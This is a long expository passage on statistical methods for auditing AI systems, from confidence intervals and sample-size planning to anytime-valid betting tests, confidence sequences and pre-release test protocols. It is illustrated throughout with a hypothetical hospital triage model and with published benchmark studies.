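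Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended intervals based on the central limit theorem for language-model tests and considered the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases. This conflicts with Bowyer and colleagues less than it seems to, because Miller had large tests in mind and thought new ones should contain at least 1,000 questions, while Bowyer and colleagues were concerned with specialised tests that have tens or hundreds. They decline to give a size at which the Wald interval becomes safe, since this depends on the case. An auditor can avoid choosing a threshold by always using the Wilson interval, which is no worse on large tests.

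### Who has to prove what

The test on 500 patients did not establish whether the triage model is at least 95% accurate, so the auditor's starting assumption determines whether the model passes.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this as a question of hypothesis testing. The auditor begins with a null hypothesis, which stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough, and sets in advance how often the test may wrongly reject it. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption because whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof.

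Suppose the auditor accepts a 2.5% chance of wrongly rejecting the presumption, which corresponds to one end of a 95% interval. For 500 patients, the Wilson method gives the following rules.

| Correct answers out of 500 | Auditor presumes compliance | Auditor presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 465 or fewer | Fail | Fail |
| 466 to 484 | Pass | Fail |
| 485 or more | Pass | Pass |

The model's 475 correct answers fall in the middle row. A hospital that reads "the auditor found no evidence of non-compliance" could easily mistake this for proof that the model is 95% accurate, but the auditor would have reported the same finding for a model with 466 correct answers.

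The presumption also affects the company's incentive to disclose evidence. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes compliance, the company gains nothing by supplying more. With only 20 test patients, an exact test would fail the triage model only if the model got 16 or fewer right, and a model with a true accuracy of 85% would pass nearly two times in three. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, even a perfect score on 20 patients is not enough to pass. The company would need at least 72 patients without an error, so it has reason to provide more data.

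Cen and Alur find the same ambiguity in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law requires the audits to be "statistically significant" but doesn't specify the null hypothesis. A statistically significant result can count against a null hypothesis but can't confirm it. If the null hypothesis is that a tool is unbiased, and the tool really is unbiased, no amount of data will reliably produce the significant result that the law seems to require.

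For a safety claim like the triage company's, presuming non-compliance is the better rule. The company chose the figure and can pay for the test, while the hospital's patients are the ones harmed if it is wrong. The case for this rule is weaker when a regulator wants to punish a company, because the usual reasons for presuming innocence apply. Either way, the auditor should write down the presumption before seeing any results.

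### How many cases to plan for

Under a presumption of non-compliance, a good model can still fail because the test was too small. A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and auditors commonly aim for 80%. The table shows roughly how many patients the laboratory needs for an 80% chance that the lower end of the Wilson interval is above 95%.

| True accuracy of the model | Patients needed |
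|---|---|
| 96% | 3,500 |
| 97% | 810 |
| 98% | 330 |

The required sample roughly quadruples each time the gap between the true accuracy and the claimed accuracy halves. If a model's true accuracy is exactly 95%, its maker will almost never be able to prove "at least 95%", whatever the sample size, but could prove "at least 93%" with about 1,170 patients. A company that wants its claims to pass an audit should therefore claim somewhat less than it measures.

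Planning matters as much when the audit compares two systems. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two language models:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives 80% power, and the variance measures how much the difference between the two models' scores changes from question to question. With a variance of 1/9, which Miller considers reasonable, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 969 questions. With 500 questions, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 4.2 points or more, so an auditor who finds "no significant difference" has learned little about smaller ones.

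The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Japan and the United States, tells outside evaluators in its *Best Practice* guide (2026) to check a test's statistical power before choosing it. The guide builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, on automated tests of language models and AI agents. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and took comments until 31 March. The draft divides the work into defining objectives and choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

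### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some claims concern failures that should be very rare. If a test finds none, the auditor can use a shortcut called the rule of three.

Let f be the true failure rate. The chance of passing one test is 1 − f, so the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which passing all n tests has a 5% probability, the auditor sets (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is approximately 3/n.

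If a system has no failures in 300 independent tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, with 95% confidence. This limit is one-sided, so the entire 5% risk of error is that the true rate is higher. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval would be slightly higher, at about 1.2%.

The tests that count are those in which the failure could have happened. If the triage company claims that its model misses at most 1% of urgent patients, the laboratory needs 300 urgent patients and not a single miss. At the hospital in the example, where 6% of arrivals are urgent, that means collecting data on about 5,000 arrivals. The 60 urgent patients in the original test could have shown at best that the model misses no more than about 5%. (It actually missed half.)

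A claim can still be supported after a failure, but it takes more tests. The 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 475 or 630 tests. The auditor has to fix the number of tests and the permitted failures beforehand. A laboratory that keeps adding patients until the result looks good needs different methods, because checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false pass.

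A good system can fail this test. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 tests. The rule also becomes impractical for very rare failures, since a claim of one failure in a million would need three million clean tests. An auditor then has to rely on other evidence, such as tests that use deliberately difficult inputs. The rule of three does not apply to those tests because their inputs are not a random sample of real use.

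### Comparing two models on the same cases

A hospital may want to know whether a new version of the triage model is better than the old one. ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), compares a new model at 97.8% accuracy with an older one at 96.2% but does not give the number of test cases. On 500 cases, the new model would make 11 errors and the old one 19.

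An auditor who knows only the two percentages must treat them as results from separate samples. The difference is 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to +3.7, so chance could explain it. If both models saw the same 500 patients, the auditor can make a better comparison by looking at each model's result for each patient.

McNemar's test uses only the patients on whom exactly one model was right, because the others give no evidence that either model is more accurate. Suppose the new model fixes 10 of the old model's errors and adds 2 of its own, which gives 12 such patients. If the two models were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be the one that was right for any of these patients, as in 12 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two or fewer heads in 12 tosses is 79/4,096, or about 1.9%. Doubling this, because the imbalance could have gone either way, gives a p-value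 of about 0.04. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if there were no real difference, and many researchers call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

Now suppose the two models share no errors, so the new model fixes all 19 of the old model's errors and adds 11 new ones. The accuracies are still 97.8% and 96.2%, but there are now 30 informative patients, split 19 to 11. A fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 20% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.20. If instead the new model fixed 8 errors and added none, the p-value would be below 0.01.

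The same pair of percentages can therefore be strong evidence of an improvement or hardly any evidence at all. An auditor should ask for case-by-case results, which company brochures seldom include. An ISO/IEC specification requires developers to test all the models in a comparison on the same data, and it lists McNemar's test among its methods.

Miller gives a formula for how much comparing two language models question by question reduces the variance of the difference between their scores. If the two models' scores vary equally across questions and have a correlation of 0.5, meaning that they tend to do badly on the same questions, the variance is halved. (The paper's worked example gives a reduction of a third, which is an arithmetic error.) In Miller's invented example, a model called Dreadnought beats its rival Galleon on two tests out of three, but after the paired analysis, the only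 statistically significant difference is Galleon's win on the 5,000-question mathematics test.

### Many comparisons at once

Audits usually test more than one criterion. If a model meets all 20 criteria in an audit, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks. With 20 checks, each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, instead of 0.05, to count as significant, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The correction works even if the checks are related, but it makes real problems harder to detect. The p-value of 0.04 from McNemar's test on the two triage models would not be significant with even two comparisons, because the threshold would be 0.025.

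A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the problems the auditor reports. In the usual version, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold equal to its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of checks. The auditor then flags every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. Suppose the four smallest p-values out of 20 are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni flags only the first, but this method flags all four because their thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01.

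The choice of correction depends on the consequences of a finding. Bonferroni is appropriate when each finding leads to a fine. If a finding instead prompts an engineer to take a closer look, controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense, because missing a real problem is probably worse than investigating a false one. Both methods require the auditor to report the number of checks, including those that found nothing. Cen and Alur warn that drawing fresh data for every check solves neither problem, and that corrections are harder when nobody knows in advance how many audits there will be.

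### Test cases that come in groups

All the formulas so far assume independent cases. Suppose the laboratory's 500 cases come from 100 patients who each visited five times. If a patient's symptoms cause the model to make an error on one visit, they will probably do so again, so the fifth visit adds less information than a new patient would.

A common approximation divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With five visits per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, and the 500 visits provide about as much information as 167 independent patients. The Wilson interval for 95% accuracy widens to roughly 90.6–97.4%.

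Miller measured this effect on language models from Anthropic using clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between results in the same group.

| Test | How its questions are grouped | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Several questions per text passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | Several questions per text passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
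| MGSM | The same problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, the clustered standard error is three times the ordinary one. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, DROP's 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H also groups its questions by passage, but the correction barely changes its standard error. An auditor can't infer the size of the effect from the test's format and has to compute it.

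Clustered standard errors also rely on the central limit theorem and need many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them fell short of 95% coverage on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups reached it. A test with thousands of cases from three hospitals may therefore provide very little evidence about performance at a fourth, because the sample size for that question is closer to three.

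### Language models and benchmark accuracy

Many language models add another source of variation because they can give different answers to the same question. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this variation. In an example by Miller, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds in total. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, so asking a model 500 questions ten times each does not produce 5,000 independent cases.

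Miller advises against lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the system under test. In one of Miller's examples, the change alone raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

The choice of questions matters only if the auditor wants to generalise beyond them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, a standard test that many developers use. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. If a model always gave the same answer to a given question, one run would measure its benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy would remain uncertain.

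NIST's *New Report* summarizes a comparison of methods for estimating benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. The comparison used 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The standard method takes the average score and computes an interval from the spread across questions. According to the report, this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. For a buyer who cares about the wider population rather than the benchmark itself, the higher score in such a pair doesn't justify paying more.

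Keller and colleagues favour an alternative, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that the odds of a correct answer depend on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and that the difficulties follow a bell curve. It estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so the estimate for each question draws on the results of every language model that attempted it. When its assumptions hold, it gives estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from a simple average, but with narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions than the simple average, although evaluators can check some of them. For a pass-or-fail audit of one system, the simple average with a correct interval is easier to defend to a company that disputes the result.

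Auditors can also use the mixed model to find problems with the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulty of the questions was only weakly related to the difficulty their writers had assigned. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on problems about whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, while results on the argument problems varied more between attempts at the same question. An auditor who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain more from extra questions about tables and from extra attempts at the argument problems.

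### Making scarce human labels go further

Test cases are often plentiful, but the correct answers for them are hard to get. A hospital has thousands of past patients on file, but labelling each case takes senior doctors' time. Researchers have looked for ways to get the same precision from fewer human labels.

Careful selection of test cases can reduce the number needed. In 2024, *tinyBenchmarks* used 100 selected questions to estimate language models' accuracy on the whole of MMLU, a general-knowledge test more than 100 times as long, with an average error below two percentage points. The method looks for questions on which a model's success or failure predicts its results on many others. Those patterns come from earlier models, and *tinyBenchmarks* warned that they can mislead when, for example, the new model specialises in one field. Auditors are likely to encounter such unusual models.

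In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) divided a language model's answers into bands by the confidence the model reported in them. They obtained the true labels for a random sample from each band, then estimated overall accuracy by weighting each band's accuracy by its share of all answers. The models were mostly overconfident, but the method stays valid because it uses the confidence figures only to sort the answers, not as a substitute for the labels.

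How the auditor divides the labels among the bands matters more than the sorting itself. In a test on GPT-5.5, with 200 labels and a true accuracy of 80.5%, taking the same number from each band gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, while taking them in proportion to band size gave 2.46. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. The equal split was therefore much worse than not sorting at all, and the proportional split would save only about a fifth of the labels that random sampling needs for the same error.

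A more ambitious method uses a second language model to judge the answers and human labels only to measure how reliable the judge is. If the judge accepts a share s of correct answers, a share a of wrong ones and a share q of all answers, the true accuracy is (q − a)/(s − a). For example, if the judge accepts 95% of correct answers, 40% of wrong ones and 85% overall, the true accuracy is 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Uncertainty about s and a makes the result uncertain too, especially when s and a are close together.

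Using one model to judge another rarely saved human labels. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a judge with another model on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Even under favourable assumptions, only 6 needed fewer labels than a direct random audit. None did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time but would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. Since GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

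Related methods, called prediction-powered inference, use a small labelled sample to correct an estimate from many machine judgements. They can help when the machine judge is good and the labelled sample is reasonably large. With very few labels, estimating how far to trust the judge adds uncertainty. For an audit limited to a few hundred labels, a random sample is hard to improve on and much easier to explain in a report.

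### Errors that no interval covers

A larger sample reduces chance variation but does not correct labeling errors, leakage between training and test data, or a poor choice of population.

Errors in the labels can bias the measured accuracy even when the sample is large. Suppose the triage model is right about 98% of patients and the panel of doctors about 97%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The two will agree on about 95.1% of patients. With 50,000 patients, the interval around the measured accuracy would run from about 94.9% to 95.3%, far below the true 98%. If the doctors and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the model instead looks better than it is.

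ISO/IEC suggests measuring how well the people who label the cases agree, with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If two doctors each call 6% of patients urgent, they would agree on about 89% of patients by chance alone. Agreement on 95% of patients would therefore give a kappa of only about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Machine graders need the same scrutiny, and the international network's guide tells evaluators to check them against human judgements on a representative sample.

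Leaked test items inflate the score. If 100 of the 500 patients were in the training data and the model had memorised them, its 475 correct answers would be those 100 plus 375 of the other 400. Its accuracy on new patients would be just under 94%, but the interval would still centre on about 95%. The most direct remedy is to keep the test data secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme announced in July 2026 in which NIST tests models on datasets that their developers cannot see.

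Sampling from the wrong population is the hardest error to rule out, because the test results may show no sign of it. Even generalized accuracy extends only to questions like those in the benchmark. In comments on NIST's AI 800-2 draft, Princeton scholars described a gap between benchmark scores and results in real use, drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models and on reports from the field. Adding benchmark questions would narrow the interval around the score but would not close that gap.

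## Statistical theory: tests chosen along the way and repeated checks

The intervals and tests in the previous section assume that the auditor decided how many cases to test, and how to choose them, before seeing any results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that people who test AI systems often use as few as 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way which ones to try and when to stop. This saves money, but it makes the ordinary formulas invalid.

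### Looking at the results more than once

Suppose a laboratory compares two equally accurate versions of the triage model. It runs a significance test after every 100 patients and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, a practice statisticians call optional stopping. Each additional test increases the chance of a false positive.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the false-alarm rates that result when a trial repeatedly compares two treatments at equally spaced intervals, and the stricter threshold that brings the overall rate back to 5%.

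| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm | Corrected threshold for each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

The false alarm rate here is 14%, lower than the roughly 23% from five separate tests on new patients, because each look reuses the earlier patients' data. The rate rises to 53% with 1,000 looks, and an auditor who never stops looking is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

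Pocock applied the correction to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth analysis the p-value was about 0.04, which would have counted as significant in a trial with one analysis. It was above the corrected threshold of 0.0158, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive. The correction is simple, but the auditor has to fix the number of looks in advance. The guarantee no longer holds if a laboratory adds a sixth look because the fifth was close.

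### Choosing the next case from earlier results

Optional stopping affects when the test ends. An auditor who follows up on early failures also changes what the test measures.

Suppose the triage model fails on 2% of patients under 80 and on 20% of older patients, who make up a tenth of arrivals. Its overall failure rate is 3.8%. If an auditor notices a few early failures among the older patients and then draws half of the test cases from that group, the measured failure rate will be about 11%. With a few hundred cases, the ordinary confidence interval around 11% excludes the true rate.

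The auditor acted reasonably, since the problem is among the older patients. But the result is evidence about a group of patients, and the auditor needs a method that treats it that way.

### Testing by betting

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews a family of methods in which the auditor bets against the claim under test. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most 5%, and the auditor suspects it is 10%.

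1. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. For each failure, the auditor multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.05, or 2.
3. For each pass, the auditor multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947.
4. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor rejects the claim.

Each multiplier is the probability of the result if the failure rate is 10%, divided by its probability if the rate is 5%. A failure therefore doubles the auditor's stake, and a pass multiplies it by about 0.947. After eight failures in 40 tests, the stake is 2⁸ × 0.947³², or about 45, and the auditor can reject the claim. Six failures in 40 would bring it to only about 10.

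The stake is an example of an e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true. A running stake that keeps this property whenever the auditor stops is called an e-process. E-values are easy to combine. If two laboratories test the model on separate patients and end with stakes of 5 and 6, they can multiply the stakes to get 30, which is enough to reject the claim, though neither stake is enough alone.

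### Why the auditor can stop at any time

If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the expected multiplier for the next case is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 0.10 + 0.90 = 1. If the rate is lower, the expected multiplier is below 1. So when the claim is true, the auditor cannot expect to gain on any round, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

No stopping rule can turn a fair game into a profitable one. Suppose the auditor plans to stop when the stake reaches 20, or after some large number of tests if it never does. The expected stake at the end is at most 1. Let p be the chance that the stake has reached 20 by then. Because the stake is never negative, its expected value is at least 20p, so 20p is at most 1 and p is at most 5%. This holds for any number of tests, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in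 1939.

The auditor can therefore check the stake after every case and stop because the budget has run out or a manager wants an answer. A false rejection can happen only if the stake reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that. Such guarantees are called anytime-valid.

The auditor can also use earlier results to choose the next case, but only if the claim applies to each group the cases come from. In the example above, a bet that concentrates on patients over 80 will probably reject the false claim that the model fails on at most 5% of patients in every age group. It would be the wrong test of the true claim that the model fails on at most 5% of patients overall.

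The auditor must still fix each bet before seeing the result, and can't run ten betting schemes and report only the most successful one. The auditor may average the ten stakes if the weights were set beforehand.

### The price in power

A laboratory that commits to exactly 40 cases can use an exact test to reject the 5% claim if it finds five failures. A betting test checked only after the fortieth case needs seven failures, because its flexibility reduces its power somewhat.

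The test's power also depends on the auditor's bet. Suppose the auditor bets on a failure rate of 10%. If the true rate is 10%, the stake takes at least 145 cases on average to reach 20. If it is 20%, the minimum average falls to about 31. But if it is 7%, the stake tends to shrink because the gains from the extra failures don't make up for the losses on passes, so the test will probably never show that the model's claim is false. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a valid e-process can also have no power if its rejection threshold is badly chosen. To guard against a poor bet, the auditor can spread the stake over several possible failure rates or update the assumed rate after each case, using only the results so far.

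An experiment in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used a betting test to check gateways, services that pass customers' queries to a language model and might secretly send some to a different one. When 30% of queries were diverted, the test detected the switch more than 99% of the time. It needed an average of about 28 queries when the substitute was another size of the same model and 68 when it was an unrelated model. On honest gateways, it raised a false alarm in 0.45% of runs, compared with 2.35% for an older sequential test, though both were set to allow 5%. When the models' answers were difficult to tell apart, the betting test was still inconclusive at its limit of 200 queries.

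### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is the equivalent for estimates. It gives an interval after every case, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only for one sample size fixed in advance. To construct a confidence sequence, the auditor bets separately against each possible accuracy and keeps the values for which the stake has stayed below 20. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) develops versions that shrink towards zero width as data accumulate and require few assumptions about the data's distribution.

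For the triage model's 475 correct answers out of 500, the Wilson interval runs from 92.7% to 96.6%. A common confidence sequence, which gives equal weight to all possible accuracies, runs from about 90.6% to 97.8% for the same results. It is nearly twice as wide, and matching the Wilson interval's width would take more than three times as many patients. A laboratory that will test exactly 500 patients and check the results once has no reason to accept the wider interval.

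Bayesian methods offer an alternative that requires less testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that ends a language-model test once the estimate is precise enough, on the principle that Bayesian conclusions depend only on the data and the starting assumptions, not on why data collection ended. This principle does not limit how often the auditor will be wrong if those assumptions are poor.

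### Searching for groups where a model fails

Zhou and colleagues designed an audit around two opposing hypotheses. One is that the model reaches a target accuracy in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. The other is that the auditor's search will settle on a failing group within a set budget of cases, such as 40. The auditor bets against both, stopping and rejecting a hypothesis when the stake against it reaches 20. Rejecting the hypothesis about the model means it has a failing group, and rejecting the one about the search means the model has passed.

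A pass shows only that the auditor had not settled on a failing group after using the budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass approaches a certificate for the whole model only when the budget is large and the search is sure to eventually find a failing group if one exists. They also prove that no valid test can justify a pass early, because an auditor who has found no failing group after 30 cases might still find one by the 40th.

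In a simulation with the 448 science questions of GPQA, an imaginary model had a weakness in chemistry and at least 85% accuracy elsewhere. An auditor who knew about the weakness needed only 15 to 25 answers to prove it. A program that used earlier answers to choose the next questions needed more, but it did much better than sampling plans fixed in advance, which often passed the faulty model. The most powerful betting test updated the assumed failure rate as it went and allowed for a learning period before the program found the weakness.

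Zhou and colleagues then audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Across 81 notes and 28 categories, the system agreed with human experts in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement within single categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The overall score meets a target of 83%, but 11 categories fall below it. The auditing program drew most of its cases from these weak categories, although it had no prior information about which ones they were.

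### Choosing which labels to check

An auditor who needs an overall figure can still concentrate on suspicious cases if they record how likely each case was to be chosen. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses this in ATLAS, a method for checking the labels in a fixed dataset. ATLAS predicts how often experts would correct the labels in each group of records, then samples more from groups that are large and uncertain. When an expert's verdict differs from the prediction, ATLAS gives the difference more weight if the record was unlikely to be chosen. This removes the bias that distorted the 11% figure above. Poor predictions make the audit slower, but the confidence sequence stays valid.

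The main test used 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where landowners can earn "biodiversity credits" for the species on their land. Mislabelling cattle as a lion would inflate a diversity score far more than confusing two common antelopes. The submitted labels gave a score of 8.16, and the experts' corrections reduced it to 4.94.

The table shows how many expert checks each method needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. The sequential figures are medians over 100 simulated audits.

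| Method | Can the auditor stop at any time? | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wald interval | No | 1,481 |
| Serfling's interval (no bell-curve approximation) | No | 4,154 |
| Earlier confidence sequence, random sampling | Yes | 4,021 |
| ATLAS, random sampling | Yes | 814 |
| ATLAS, targeted sampling | Yes | 603 |

The earlier confidence sequence needed 2.7 times as many checks as the Wald interval, but the comparison favors Wald because Lin and colleagues gave it the true variance, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Most of ATLAS's reduction in checks comes from its predictions, since it needs only 814 checks even with random sampling. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that with simpler confidence sequences, the reweighting can make targeted sampling slower than random sampling.

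Lin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian version on the diversity score. It needed a median of only 250 checks, and its interval at the stopping point contained the true score in 96 of 100 audits. But the intervals contained the true score at every check in only 71 audits, so an auditor who stopped for some other reason could have reported an interval that missed it.

### A budget for claims

The methods so far let an auditor test one claim repeatedly. *TACET* (Abuah, 2026) covers an analyst who makes many claims from the same data. Tacet is a programming tool that gives the analyst an error budget, initially 0.025. Each claim uses half of the remaining budget, and Tacet accepts the claim only if its p-value is no higher than the amount used. Each accepted claim adds 0.025 to the budget.

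The order in which claims are tested can therefore change which ones pass. Suppose an analyst has two claims with p-values of 0.002 and 0.014, and the first limit is 0.0125. If the analyst tests the stronger claim first, it passes and the next limit rises to about 0.019, so the weaker claim passes too. If the analyst tests the weaker claim first, it fails and only the stronger one passes.

Abuah applied Tacet to the public ranking for SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI systems fix software bugs. The ranking's 134 entries imply 8,911 claims that one system beats another. Tacet accepted none of them when it considered them in the order a reader meets them. The bugs come from only 12 software projects, and when Abuah treated each project as one unit of evidence, no p-value could be lower than about 0.0005. After five rejected claims, Tacet's limit for accepting a claim was already below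 that. When he treated the 468 bugs as independent, Tacet accepted 5,518 claims, so the grouping decision mattered far more than the budget.

The budget isn't especially powerful. On the same grouped data, an established correction for related tests accepted 2,038 claims. On 26 claims about BIG-Bench Hard, Tacet accepted 19, the same number as the usual method of controlling the false discovery rate. Tacet's advantage is that the analyst doesn't have to know the number of claims in advance. However, its guarantee isn't anytime-valid. It applies at a point fixed beforehand, so it doesn't cover an analyst who stops when the budget runs out. The guarantee also fails if the analyst leaves out unsuccessful claims.

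### What the guarantees assume

Anytime-valid methods protect against the errors that stopping early can cause, but they still depend on how the cases are chosen and ordered. Zhou and colleagues' test requires the auditor to draw cases at random from the chosen group. If that group is patients over 80, an auditor who picks the strangest ones by hand, or has a language model invent them, learns only about those cases. *Knowing When to Stop* points out that Inspect, a popular testing package, doesn't shuffle questions unless the user asks it to. If a test starts with its easiest questions, stopping early will make the model look better than it is. A separate problem arises if the supplier updates the model halfway through, because the test no longer has a single failure rate to measure.

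In *There are natural scores*, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2021) raised a broader objection to the betting approach, asking its supporters for real examples in which the sampling assumptions are themselves uncertain. ATLAS partly answers this objection because its auditor controls the sampling from a fixed dataset, but auditors of deployed systems rarely have that control. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, a position paper without new experiments, calls for continuous monitoring of the risk that a system breaks its requirements, but acknowledges that the right answers may arrive late or never.

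A similar problem arose in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica judged it biased because its false-positive rates differed by race. Its developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for each group. The two sides were testing different criteria, so more careful stopping rules would not have settled the dispute.

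Technology companies already use anytime-valid methods to compare versions of their products, according to Ramdas and colleagues, but there is little evidence that commercial AI auditors use them. Zhou, Lin and Abuah all worked with simulations or with data for which they already had the answers, and none of them reports a trial by an outside auditor. Clinical trials were once in a similar position. In 1978 Pocock knew of no cancer trial that had successfully carried out a formal sequential design, although the theory was more than 30 years old.

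## Controlled tests before release: edge cases and unseen data

Even a large random sample contains few of the patients a hospital worries about most. If one arrival in 200 has both a dangerously low temperature and a half-blank intake form, a random test set of 500 will include only two or three of them. An auditor can instead run controlled tests, choosing or constructing inputs to see what the triage model does in particular circumstances. Such tests are good at finding faults but much worse at showing how often those faults will occur in use.

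### A test protocol from start to finish

A test protocol is a written plan that the laboratory completes before it sees any results. For the triage model, it could have seven steps.

1. List the risks. Doctors and nurses name the ways the model could hurt someone, such as missing a serious infection in an older patient who has no fever. The laboratory ranks these by likelihood and severity.
2. Define the intended conditions. The company states the ages, languages and types of department for which it built the model. Outside those limits, the laboratory checks whether the model gives a warning.
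3. Derive the cases. Each risk leads to at least one group of test cases, and the panel of doctors supplies the right answers.
4. Fix the pass criteria. One might be "at most 2 misses among 200 urgent patients with low temperatures", which would support a true miss rate of about 3% or less.
5. Run the tests on a numbered version of the model, with recorded settings.
6. Log every input, output and error, including runs that crashed.
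7. Retest after any change. The laboratory reruns all the cases, because a repair in one place can cause a fault in another.

Testers have to set the pass criteria before they run the test. A laboratory that chooses its limit after seeing five misses will be tempted to justify five. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), the final draft of TS 42119-2, also places risk identification before test design.

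*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) allows evaluators to refine prompts and scoring rules between runs if they document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The final score should then come from new cases, because the evaluators have tuned the test to the earlier ones.

### Input classes and boundary values

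Testers can't try every possible input, so they divide the values of each input into classes and expect the system to treat all values in a class alike. For body temperature, the classes might be below 35°C, 35 to 38°C, and above 38°C, plus a class for invalid entries such as a blank, a zero, or a Fahrenheit reading of 98.6. The tester takes cases from every class, then adds boundary values, which lie at or just beside the limits, such as 34.9, 35.0 and 35.1. Programmers often make mistakes at these limits, for example by writing "less than" where they meant "at most".

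A single unexpected value can cause a disaster. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's and caused a numerical conversion to fail. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field led to a division by zero that crashed the local network and disabled the ship.

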